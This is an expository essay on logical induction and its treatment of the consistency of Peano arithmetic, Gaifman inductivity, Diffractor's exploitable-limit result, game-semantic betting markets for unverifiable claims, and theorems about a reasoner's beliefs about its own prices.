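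A logical inductor doubts Con, but it learns to expect no proof of a contradiction up to any particular length. Let f(n) be a tower of n 10s, each the exponent of the one below, so that f(3) is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The nth claim is that no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short, and the axioms prove of each one that it is not such a proof, so the claim is a theorem for every n. A program can also write the claim down quickly, by describing f instead of writing out the number. By provability induction, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1. The same is true for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

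This trust also extends to stronger theories. ZFC, the axioms of set theory that most mathematicians use, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor given only theorems of Peano arithmetic still learns to expect that no proof of any given length derives a contradiction from ZFC.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these results are unimpressive alone, because a program could do the same by assuming every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But such a program would treat many inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time. Suppose another program can quickly generate a sequence of inconsistent theories, and the shortest contradiction in the nth theory is too long for any computer to store. The probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent still approaches 1 as n grows. Provability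 induction applies here too, because a long enough search would find each contradiction, which makes the inconsistency of each theory a theorem.

A logical inductor is therefore good at judging theories when the question concerns a search that could end. Garrabrant and colleagues joke that if you ask it whether Peano arithmetic is consistent in general, it will start "waxing philosophical about non-standard numbers".

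### Two reasoners who never agree

Non-dogmatism rules out only 0 and 1 as limit prices for Con. For any fraction between them, we can build a logical inductor with that limit price by making a small change to the standard algorithm.

Suppose we want a limit price of 0.9. We add one more trader to the algorithm's combined trader. It has no budget limit, and it orders 0.9 − p shares of Con whenever the price is p. At a price of 0.50 it buys 0.4 of a share, so it gains 20 cents if Con is true and loses 20 cents if Con is false. Weighting these results by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an average gain of 16 cents, or 0.4² dollars. In general, the weighted average gain on each day is the square of the distance between the price and 0.9.

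The algorithm still limits the whole combination's gains to 1 dollar, and the other traders in it can never be more than 2 dollars down. The new trader can therefore never be more than 3 dollars ahead, whether Con is true or false. Its weighted average gain is also at most 3 dollars, so the squared distances can never add up to more than 3, and the price must approach 0.9. The new trader can lose at most 27 dollars, so its losses cannot offset unlimited winnings by another trader, and the market still meets the logical induction criterion.

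Replacing 0.9 with 0.1 gives a second logical inductor, which eventually assigns a low probability to the consistency of arithmetic. The two inductors receive the same theorems on the same days, and both have every property that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors. Their probabilities for Con will always differ, and no theorem of Peano arithmetic will ever count against either of them.

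We can describe their disagreement in terms of complete extensions of the axioms. A complete extension answers every question the axioms leave open, without contradicting itself. As *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains, Gaifman showed that any coherent probabilities for a theory amount to a weighting of its complete extensions. One of our inductors ends up putting 90% of the weight on extensions in which Con is true, and the other puts 10% on them. But if arithmetic is about only the ordinary whole numbers, only one complete extension is correct, and no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic will put all its weight on that one.

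This freedom resembles the usual position in Bayesian philosophy, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the Bayesian establishment view. On this view, rationality requires coherent beliefs and a particular way of revising them, but no particular starting point. Logical induction is stricter about long series of digits of π, because enough wrong answers will eventually eliminate a bad way of pricing them. But the axioms never settle Con, so a reasoner can keep whatever opinion its design produced.

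### What simplicity adds

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a limit on how extreme the prices of independent sentences can be, which they call the Occam bounds. Let κ(φ) be the complexity of a sentence φ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For every logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that

C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup> ≤ P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>

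for every independent sentence φ. Simple sentences therefore stay further from 0 and 1 than complicated ones have to.

For a single sentence, these bounds are extremely weak. If the shortest program that prints Con has 1,000 bits, the limit price of Con must be at least C divided by about 10<sup>301</sup>. C can differ between inductors, and the theorem does not specify how small it might be. The bounds only constrain how quickly prices can approach 0 or 1 as sentences become more complicated.

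Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related theorem about whole theories, which can have infinitely many axioms. If a program can list a theory's axioms and they are consistent with what the inductor already accepts, the limit probability that they are all true is greater than zero. For example, if ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts with only the rules of logic cannot, in the limit, give each ZFC axiom a probability of 50% and treat them as independent. That would give the first 20 together a probability of about one in a million, and all of them together a probability of zero.

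Logical inductors can make predictions about the physical world. Suppose we add new symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on to the language, each a sentence that the axioms never mention. The nth symbol could mean that it rains on the nth day of some record. Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction uses a function called the universal semimeasure to give every finite series of answers a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limit probability for every such series is more than some fixed fraction of Solomonoff's. If that fraction is 1/1,024, the limit probabilities do at most 10 bits worse in total than Solomonoff's method on the usual logarithmic score, however long the record grows.

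No program can predict this well, for a reason that Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1963 and Sterkenburg summarizes. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A universal predictor should learn this sequence because it is computable, but the given predictor never does. Putnam's argument does not apply to a logical inductor's limit prices, because no program can compute them exactly.

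The limit prices also do better than Solomonoff's method on mathematics. The universal semimeasure gives probability zero to the set of all complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, while a logical inductor that starts with only the rules of logic gives it a positive probability. So we can't get a good mathematical reasoner by conditioning Solomonoff's method on one more axiom each day, because the joint probability of the axioms shrinks to zero and probabilities conditional on them may then behave badly.

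These theorems describe how the limit prices would respond to new information. They are useful for predicting rain, because the record keeps growing, but they are of little use for Con unless somebody adds an axiom that bears on it.

### From every instance to the general claim

A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes confident that the theory has no proof of a contradiction up to a million symbols long, or even up to a length given by a tower of a million 10s, but it never becomes certain that the theory has no such proof of any length. Many people would call this too cautious. Gaifman inductivity, the thirteenth of Garrabrant and colleagues' desiderata, would forbid it by requiring a reasoner's belief in a general claim to approach certainty as the reasoner sees all the claim's instances.

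Will Sawin and Abram Demski discovered a serious problem with it in 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later produced *Logical Induction*. According to the title of their report, given in MIRI's *New report* (2014), computable probabilities that come to believe true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences will disbelieve some true Π<sub>2</sub> sentences. A Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, such as Con or Goldbach's conjecture, says that every number passes a certain test that a program can carry out. A Π<sub>2</sub> sentence says that for every number there is another such that the two together pass such a test. The twin prime conjecture is a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence because it says that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

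A sentence about its own price shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a program computes prices that converge, satisfy Gaifman inductivity, and are coherent enough that two claims known to exclude each other never both end up with high prices. Let S be the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 0.01 on infinitely many days".

1. Suppose that S is false. Then there is some day N after which the price of S is always at least 0.01.
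2. "The price of S is at least 0.01 on every day after N" is then a true general claim, and a program can check it one day at a time. By Gaifman inductivity, its price approaches 1.
3. This claim rules out S, so the price of S must approach 0. But then it falls below 0.01, which contradicts step 1.
4. So S is true. Its price is below 0.01 infinitely often, and because the price converges, its limit is at most 0.01.

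S is a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence, because it claims that for every day there is a later day with a low price. The same argument works with 0.0001 or any other threshold above 0. MIRI's published abstract refers to "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true sentences. A program that always generalises correctly from instances must therefore be badly wrong about some slightly more complicated truths.

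Mercier and colleagues prove a related result for probabilities that are fully coherent and satisfy a stronger version of Gaifman's condition, which applies to claims of any complexity. Such probabilities must be 1 for every truth about the whole numbers and 0 for every falsehood. The proof starts with claims that a program can check. The axioms settle these, so they get the right probability. Gaifman's condition determines the probability of "every number passes this test" from its instances, so that claim gets the right probability too. The instances of a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence are one step simpler than the sentence itself, so their probabilities are already right, and the condition then gives the sentence the right probability. The same argument works at every higher level of complexity.

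A program whose guesses converged to these probabilities would yield a formula that defines truth in arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no such formula exists. Mercier and colleagues show that Gaifman's condition does not need to be assumed separately, because it follows from the ordinary laws of probability if the reasoner considers only structures whose numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. A perfectly coherent reasoner who ruled out non-standard numbers would therefore know the answer to every question in arithmetic.

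Gaifman and Marc Snir had already noticed part of this in 1982. They were interested in uncertainty about the physical world, so they were willing to give every arithmetical truth a probability of 1 and required only the probabilities of simple physical claims to be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic in the language, because the definable probabilities then cover claims such as "the fiftieth swan is white" but not claims that make serious use of arithmetic.

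The permanent doubt about Con therefore follows from something we want, a coherent limit that a program can approach. The doubt can be small. We could build a logical inductor whose limit price for Con is 0.999999, which is probably close to what many mathematicians would say. But the criterion gives no reason to prefer this inductor to one with a limit price of 0.000001.

### Probabilities that a program can only approach

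Without Gaifman's condition, a program can approach coherent probabilities for arithmetic, but Mercier and colleagues proved that it still cannot compute them. They also proved that it cannot even produce lower bounds that rise towards each sentence's probability, or upper bounds that fall towards it.

A logical inductor avoids this result because its daily prices are computable but not fully coherent, while its limit prices are coherent but not computable. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a "middle ground", a computable function that is not logically omniscient but still learns logic in some sense. Logical induction fits this description quite well, but they don't discuss it. One of their suggestions is to require only that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. Garber imposed a very similar condition in 1983.

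Mercier and colleagues have a better case when they object that probabilities a program can only approach are useless to us. Their example goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. A program can approach these probabilities by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices when it finds a refutation. But if nothing earlier in the list settles Con, the reasoner will become certain of whichever of Con and "not Con" comes first, and conditioning on new evidence will never change that.

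This reasoner violates non-dogmatism and so is not a logical inductor, since the trader who buys ever cheaper shares would exploit it. However, the general complaint still applies to logical inductors, because their prices also converge at an unknown rate.

The limit price of a theorem is worth knowing because it is the theorem's truth value. The limit price of Con, however, depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, or whether someone has added a trader that pushes the price toward 0.9. Even if we could compute exactly how fast the price of Con converged, we would only learn more about that particular inductor. A faster algorithm would not help, because the criterion does not specify a correct price for Con.

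### Certain of a falsehood

So far the inductor has had true axioms. Suppose we instead give it Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "not Con", the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, this larger theory is too. If it led to a contradiction, we could use the ordinary axioms to disprove "not Con" and so prove Con, which Gödel showed is impossible.

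Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works for any deductive process, so it produces a logical inductor for this one. Once the deductive process releases "not Con", every plausible world contains a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and anyone who bets on Con loses. The price of "not Con" converges to 1, so the inductor becomes certain of "not Con" in the limit, even though it is false.

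The mistake also affects the inductor's beliefs about computer programs. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs from the axioms of Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. It will run forever, but the inductor becomes certain that it will stop. Yet the larger theory proves that no proof of a contradiction is 10 symbols long, or a million, or any other particular length. So the inductor also learns to expect that the program will still be running after any number of steps you can name.

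A trader that bets the program will never stop cannot exploit these beliefs. If it sells shares of "the program stops" for about 1 dollar each, it gains nothing, because the claim is true in every plausible world and the trader owes 1 dollar on each share. It could also buy shares of "the program does not stop within n steps" for larger and larger n. These shares do pay, but they already cost close to 1 dollar. No finite number of such claims contradicts "the program stops", so the trader can never collect money for the inductor's mistake.

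To get this inductor, we can take a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic and divide its price for "φ and not Con" by its price for "not Con", as in the usual formula for conditional probability. On early days the result may exceed 100%. Prices of 0.12 and 0.01, for example, give 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 100%. They prove that the new prices form a logical inductor for the larger theory. Non-dogmatism keeps the price of "not Con" from converging to 0, which would make conditioning on it meaningless. It also lets us add a new axiom in this way whether the axiom is good or bad.

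We can instead add Con as an axiom, or start from ZFC, which proves it. Either choice makes the price of Con converge to 1. But Gödel's theorem also applies to the stronger theory, so if we start from ZFC, the sentence "ZFC is consistent" is in the position Con was in before. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a still stronger theory with the same problem.

The guarantees of logical induction are therefore relative to the axioms. An inductor with false axioms predicts its deductive process as well as one with true axioms does, and the criterion requires only good predictions. This is a strong reason to reject the view that meeting the criterion is sufficient for good reasoning about a priori questions. Somebody still has to decide which axioms to believe, and mathematicians do that with arguments that no deductive process has output as theorems. The case against false axioms is unusually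 clear in arithmetic, where nearly everyone agrees about what the whole numbers are like.

### The exploitable limit

In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a researcher who writes as Diffractor found that a market does not meet the logical induction criterion if, from the first day, it posts the prices a logical inductor approaches in the limit and never changes them.

A trader can exploit this market using the new symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub>, …, which the axioms never mention. The first ten have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, exactly one of which must be right. The prices of these combinations add up to 1 dollar, so a share in at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. The trader can go through all such combinations, for longer and longer series of symbols, and spend 1 dollar on a different one each day. The next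 day it sells the shares back at the same price, since prices never change.

This trader can never be more than 1 dollar down. But when it holds the cheapest combination of ten symbols, it has at least 1,024 shares, which would be worth at least 1,024 dollars if that combination were right. With 20 symbols, the shares would be worth more than a million dollars. The trader's possible winnings have no limit, so it exploits the market. An ordinary logical inductor can avoid this because its prices can move. It can raise the price of a combination on the day the trader would buy it, so that the trader gets fewer shares and may have to sell them at a loss.

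It is strange that a reasoner's final, perfected opinions should count as irrational when the process of reaching them does not. Diffractor concluded that the criterion is probably too strict, and at least one commentator has given up on logical induction because of this result. The problem seems to come from the definition of exploitation, which counts possible winnings in any plausible world, however unlikely. The trader is 1 dollar down almost all the time in almost every world. (One proposal for betting on sentences that never pay out uses a market in options instead.)

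Diffractor's post suggests two ways to relax the definition. One is to ignore winnings unless they occur in a set of worlds with a probability above zero. The world in which this trader gets rich has probability zero, so no program can list it, because a logical inductor's limit prices give a positive probability to any world that a program can list. It may be unreasonable to demand protection against losses in a world that nobody could specify.

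The other suggestion is to require that a trader's net worth grow towards infinity in some world, instead of occasionally jumping to a large value and falling back to −1. A reply to the post argues that this would not be enough. A trader could spend 50 cents on a sentence priced at 50 cents or less, then 25 cents on the claim that this sentence and another are both true, priced at 25 cents or less, and so on. It would spend at most 1 dollar in total and hold at least one share of every claim. In a world where all the sentences are true, its wealth would grow forever without falling back.

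Abram Demski, who found Diffractor's result puzzling but "far from damning", has described unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion. Roughly, a trader counts as exploiting the market only if it actually makes the money. Fixed limit prices can meet this criterion. Demski also recalls a theorem, possibly with further technical conditions, that any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, instead of just one, also meets the original criterion. If the theorem is correct, we can relax the definition to include the limit prices without admitting any new general method of reasoning.

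Demski thinks *Logical Induction* should have defined its criterion for universal methods, because a method designed for a single deductive process may succeed through foreknowledge instead of learning. A fixed list of prices is an extreme example. A list that prices Con at 0.90 may be acceptable for the theorems of Peano arithmetic. But if the deductive process released "not Con", the price would stay at 0.90, and a trader could sell worthless shares of Con for 90 cents every day.

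## Betting on claims that can be neither verified nor falsified

A logical inductor with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" never loses money betting on it, because the deductive process that settles its bets relies on the same axiom. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh propose a market where the two sides of a bet settle it by playing a game. Such a market could require anyone who bets that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent to produce a contradiction.

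One complaint about logical induction is that it ignores the fact that "P(5)" implies "some x has P". It treats a world in which 5 has the property but no number does as plausible until the deductive process outputs a theorem that rules that world out. This complaint is a little unfair, since the inductor does learn such theorems in time. However, it never fully learns to infer a general claim from all its instances, and no program can do this while also having its probabilities converge to a coherent limit.

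They also object that logical induction takes a formal theory as given. They think a theory should earn trust by making a lot of money on the market. They also doubt that the method works well outside formal logic. An inductor can learn to predict rain, but it treats "it rains on day 5" and "it rains on some day" as unrelated labels unless an axiom connects them.

### Larger and larger windows

"Bob will die" is verifiable, meaning that if it is true, we will eventually be able to confirm it. A market can sell a ticket that pays $1 when Bob dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, and a ticket on it can pay $1 immediately, provided the holder returns it if Bob dies.

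"Some man is immortal" can be neither verified nor falsified. A man who has lived for 10,000 years could still die tomorrow, and however many men have died, an immortal one could be born next year. The claim has the form "for some x, for all y, P(x, y)", where we can check P for any particular x and y. "There are infinitely many primes" has the form "for all x, for some y, P(x, y)", and no amount of calculation can settle it either. Euclid's proof settles it, but only for people who accept its assumptions.

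Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that checking larger and larger finite windows can settle such bets wrongly. Under this rule, a ticket is worth $1 on day t if some x up to t passes the test for every y up to t, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the test is x ≥ y. The sentence then means that there is a largest whole number, which is false. But the ticket is worth $1 every day, because the rule allows a different x to succeed each day. On day 10 the number 10 passes every test in the window, and on day 11 the number 11 does.

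They also prove that no program can compute payouts that approach $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one. A payout approaches $1 if, for every margin, there is some day such that on all later days the payout is within that margin of $1. This definition has three quantifiers ("for every", "some" and "all"). If such a program existed, every sentence of arithmetic would be equivalent to one with this three-quantifier structure. But some sentences with four alternating quantifiers have no such equivalent, a result closely related to Tarski's theorem. The same argument rules out scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to the probabilities they report.

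Every payout rule fails on some sentence with only two quantifiers. Let S be the sentence "from some day on, the payout on this sentence is always below 50 cents", which has the same form as "some man is immortal". If S is true, its payout must approach $1, so it cannot stay below 50 cents. If S is false, its payout must approach $0, so from some day on it stays below 50 cents, which makes S true.

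### A share as an option

The remedy uses a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka devised to explain the meaning of "some" and "all". A Verifier defends a sentence and a Falsifier attacks it. The Verifier chooses x if the sentence begins with "some x", and the Falsifier chooses x if it begins with "all x". Each choice removes one quantifier, until only a statement simple enough to check is left. The Verifier wins $1 if this statement is true, and otherwise the Falsifier wins $1.

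In the market, the buyer of a share in a sentence becomes the Verifier, and the buyer of a share in its negation becomes the Falsifier. The holder of a share in "some x has P" can exchange it for a share in any instance they choose, while the holder of a share in "all x have P" must accept a share in whichever instance the opponent picks.

Suppose a share in the claim "there is a largest whole number" is priced at 30 cents. Ann buys one, and Ben puts up the other 70 cents.

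1. The sentence is "for some x, for all y, x ≥ y", so Ann moves first. She chooses 1,000 and now holds a share in "for all y, 1,000 ≥ y".
2. Ben chooses 1,001, which leaves Ann with a share in "1,000 ≥ 1,001".
3. This is false, so Ben collects the dollar, for a profit of 30 cents.

In the windows, x could grow along with y, but here Ann has to choose her number before Ben replies. Ben can always add one to it, so a trader who uses his method will take money from anyone who buys this sentence, and the price will fall towards zero.

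Players may also name several numbers at once. For instance, a Verifier could exchange "some x has P" for "P(3) or P(7)". This allows for proofs that narrow the possibilities without identifying the right one. A famous proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2<sup>√2</sup> is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is also an example. Somebody who knows only this argument can't say which example works, but can name both and win.

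The game and logical induction treat the consistency of arithmetic differently. In the game, a Falsifier who denies consistency has to name a proof of 0 = 1. If arithmetic is consistent, every candidate fails, and the Verifier wins without doing anything. So if Falsifiers always had to answer, the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" would approach 1, although the axioms never settle it. Traders who relied on the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent would lose their money. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* suggests measuring a theory's strength by the most a trader could earn by relying on it alone.

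### What the price measures

The equilibrium price is what traders will pay to play the Verifier's side, so evidence for a sentence counts only if it helps someone win the game. An informal version of the paper, *betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable*, interprets the price of "for some x, for all y, P(x, y)" as the probability that "we will construct" an x that passes for every y we will construct. This is a form of constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that one must be able to produce something to establish that it exists.

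Sometimes this makes almost no difference. The informal version describes a random grid of squares, and the question is whether some column is entirely black. The kth column starts with a black square with probability 1/k², and after n black squares the next is black with probability e<sup>−1/n²</sup>, so the longer a column stays black, the more likely its next square is to be black. The probability that at least one column is entirely black is about 28.9%. A Verifier who had to name one column before seeing any squares would choose the first, which stays black forever with probability 19.3%. Naming the first ten columns raises the chance of winning to 27.5%, and longer lists bring it arbitrarily close to 28.9%.

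The price of a share in a claim can differ from the probability that the claim is true when a winning move is hard to find or check. Littlewood proved that for some x, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is too low. But a real trader who wanted to collect would have to name such an x, which probably has more than 300 digits, and somebody would have to count the primes up to it. A share in this proven claim might therefore sell for very little.

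With three quantifiers, the problem can persist even if players have unlimited time. Let f<sub>k</sub>(n) be 1 if the kth computer program is still running after n steps, and 0 if it has stopped. The sentence "for every k, there is an n at which f<sub>k</sub> is smallest" is a theorem, because its only values are 0 and 1. To win, the Verifier must answer the Falsifier's k with an n by which program k will have stopped, if it ever does. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every k. The Falsifier has no sure way to win either, because for any particular k, some Verifier has the right number written into its program. *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic* notes more generally that no computable strategy can always win with the claim that a given function f has a minimum.

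A logical inductor would become confident of this theorem, but the game market is not guaranteed to. Boyer and Sandu (2012), in *Between proof and truth*, showed that a proof in Peano arithmetic does not always provide a computable winning strategy, and that no sound proof procedure captures every sentence that has one.

Letting the Verifier take moves back would bring the game closer to ordinary proof. *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) gives the example of a function whose first values are 10, 8, 3 and 27. The Verifier guesses that the minimum is at 0, where the value is 10. The Falsifier points to the 8, so the Verifier switches to that, then to the 3. Each switch lowers the value by at least 1, so the Verifier wins after at most ten switches, perhaps without finding the true minimum.

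### Opponents who never answer

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader can exploit their market if only the trader's cash is counted. At the equilibrium price, demand for a sentence equals demand for its negation. The buyers of the sentence then play the buyers of its negation, so traders as a whole win exactly as many games as they lose. The price of every sentence also converges, for the same reason as in a logical inductor.

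The main theorem concerns "constructively true" sentences, those for which some program playing as Verifier beats every program playing as Falsifier. It states that the price of every such sentence approaches $1. If some Falsifier program always wins instead, the price approaches $0. The proof uses a hypothetical trader who buys whenever the price of a constructively true sentence is well below $1, wins the game, and repeats this forever.

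The theorem cannot hold in general. A counterexample is the sentence S with "market price" in place of "payout", which is true if the price of S stays below 50 cents from some day on. If S is true, a program that names the right day beats every Falsifier, so the theorem requires the price to approach $1, which contradicts S. If S is false, a Falsifier can always win by waiting, after any day the Verifier names, until the price is at least 50 cents again. The theorem then requires the price to approach $0, which makes S true.

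The proof wrongly assumes that the winner gets paid. The rules let a player pass so that a program can spend several days on a move, but they don't stop it from passing forever. A Falsifier who has bet against the consistency of arithmetic can keep looking for a contradiction while the Verifier's money stays tied up. A deadline for each move would repair the proof for strategies fast enough to meet it, but a player who needed longer to find a correct move would lose despite having bet on the right side.

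Under the informal version's original rule, a player who had not yet moved was losing for the time being, and both players could revise their moves every day. A share might then be worth $1, $0, $1, $1, $0 and so on, with no obvious overall value, and traders might have to return money they had already spent. The single game was meant to avoid these problems, but the lemma on payouts implies that some difficulty of this kind was unavoidable.

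Both versions leave open what happens to the prices of sentences that are neither constructively true nor constructively false. These prices may depend on the order in which traders enter the market, and there is no result about them before they converge comparable to the one for remote digits of π. The limit prices are also not ordinary probabilities. In probability theory, the probability of "some x has P" is the limit of the probabilities of "some x up to n has P" as n grows, and the paper acknowledges that its prices cannot always obey this rule. The market therefore does not fully resolve its inventors' complaint about the link between instances and general claims.

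Differences in computing power create a further problem. Coquand discusses an example by Sergei Soloviev, in which a Verifier defends the false claim that for some x, no number is larger than f(x). The function f is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function the Falsifier's restricted programs can compute. The Verifier tries x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, taking back each losing move, until the Falsifier fails to name a large enough number. In the theoretical market, players of every ability eventually take part on both sides, but in a real one, playing for one side may cost much more than playing for the other. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market in which traders hire players, so that this cost does not distort the estimate of whether the sentence is true.

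### When there is no final fact

Every game ends in a fact that somebody can check, such as whether 1,000 ≥ 1,001 or whether a particular man is alive on a given day, but many meaningful claims never reduce to such facts. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* gives the example of "Bob committed the crime" when no future observation will directly reveal whether he did. The claim is still useful because it helps predict whether evidence will turn up, or whether office supplies will go missing if you hire Bob. The paper leaves the design of a market for such claims as an open problem.

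Other researchers replace the missing fact with another trader's prediction. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) describe a market that pays traders according to how closely their predictions match that of a carefully chosen reference trader who has more information. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which self-resolving markets predicted the share of black balls as accurately as ordinary markets, although the participants may not have understood the difference between the two. An earlier experiment found self-resolving markets slightly less accurate. But the share of black balls was a fact that the predictions could be checked against. On a philosophical question, a self-resolving market could reward people for anticipating a shared mistake.

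The later paper *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses the judgement an evaluator would reach with full information. The paper shows why the evaluator's first reaction is not enough. Suppose a claim raises the evaluator's probability for some event from 10% to 40%, but further context would reduce it to 20%. A seller who knows both facts and is paid for the immediate improvement in the forecast earns more by withholding the context. The proposed scheme therefore lets others keep adding information, and pays for each contribution only at the end, by how much it improved the decision in light of everything revealed.

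This scheme can also fail. In one of the researchers' examples, a cheap argument for the right choice has a cheap but misleading rebuttal. Answering the rebuttal costs 100, but the right choice is worth only 1, so nobody makes the original argument. The researchers hope to prove that the loss from such failures can never exceed the cost of defending the correct answer. Even that would be little comfort in philosophy, where a good reply to a one-sentence objection may take a book.

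The game can still help locate a philosophical disagreement. Consider the claim that for every population of very happy people, some larger population of barely happy people would be better. A Falsifier might name ten billion very happy people, and the Verifier might reply with a quadrillion barely happy ones. These choices eliminate both quantifiers, but the players still have to decide which population is better, and they can't settle that by calculation or observation.

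## Sentences about the reasoner's own beliefs

When people cannot settle a question by calculation or observation, they often appeal to what they would think after more reflection, which is a claim about their own future beliefs. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to such claims because a program computes its prices and arithmetic can describe programs. For example, "The price of φ on day 1,000 is above 0.70" is an ordinary sentence that the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove.

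### True only if it seems unlikely

"This sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true. The nearest equivalent for a market is the sentence χ<sub>n</sub>, "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.50".

As with the sentence χ in the description of the algorithm, buyers profit if the price is clearly below 0.50, and sellers profit if it is clearly above. If prices below 0.45 kept recurring, a trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to confirm what the price had been, make a profit of at least 55 cents, and repeat. A seller could do the same with prices above 0.55.

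This advantage disappears near 0.50. Because traders' orders must change gradually with the price, the algorithm can choose a price there at which they cancel out. The sentence is then true if the price is 0.4999 and false if it is 0.5000. There is no contradiction, because a price does not have to match a truth value. Each share wins or loses about 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which.

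Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result paradox resistance. For any fraction p between 0 and 1, if χ<sub>n</sub> is the sentence "P<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) < p", then

P<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) → p.

With p = 0.80, the price approaches 80 cents, and recurring unbiasedness implies that the fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. If 90% of these sentences were true in the long run, a trader could buy one every day and gain about 10 cents on average.

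"Logical Induction" gives the example of a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow" is. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, so you should lower it. If you become confident that it is false, you should raise your probability. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

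### Beliefs about today's prices

An inductor may be wrong about its own price for one particular sentence on one particular day, but it learns to be right about long sequences. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, … be a sequence that a program can write down efficiently, and let a<sub>n</sub> and b<sub>n</sub> be lower and upper bounds that an efficient rule can calculate from the prices. The introspection theorem concerns the claim "a<sub>n</sub> < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < b<sub>n</sub>". For any efficiently computable margins δ<sub>n</sub> that shrink to zero, there are errors ε<sub>n</sub> that also shrink to zero, such that:

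- if a<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub> < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < b<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub>, the inductor gives the claim a probability above 1 − ε<sub>n</sub>;
- if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) is outside the range from a<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub> to b<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, the inductor gives the claim a probability below ε<sub>n</sub>.

If the price of a sentence is 0.65, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price is between 0.60 and 0.70. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within the margin of a bound, and the price of χ<sub>n</sub>, the sentence that its own price is below 0.50, always ends up there. If that price stayed at 0.45, the inductor would become nearly certain that it was below 0.50. The inductor would then be nearly certain of χ<sub>n</sub>, so the price of χ<sub>n</sub> would have to be close to 1.

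### Beliefs about later prices

An inductor needs expected values as well as probabilities to reason about its future prices. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n, E<sub>n</sub>(X), as the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on. If "X > 0", "X > 0.25", "X > 0.50" and "X > 0.75" have prices of 1.00, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10 on day 4, the expected value is 0.60. Weighting each possible value by its probability, the more familiar method, could give a result above 1, because an inductor may at first assign high probabilities to several incompatible values.

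Let f(n) be some day later than n, such as day 2n or day 10<sup>n</sup>, and let "≈" mean that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem on expected future expectations applies to any sequence of such quantities that a program can describe efficiently:

E<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>("E<sub>f(n)</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>)").

An inductor's estimate today therefore equals the estimate it expects to make later. When X<sub>n</sub> is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 otherwise, this becomes a theorem about probabilities, called no expected net update:

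P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>("P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)").

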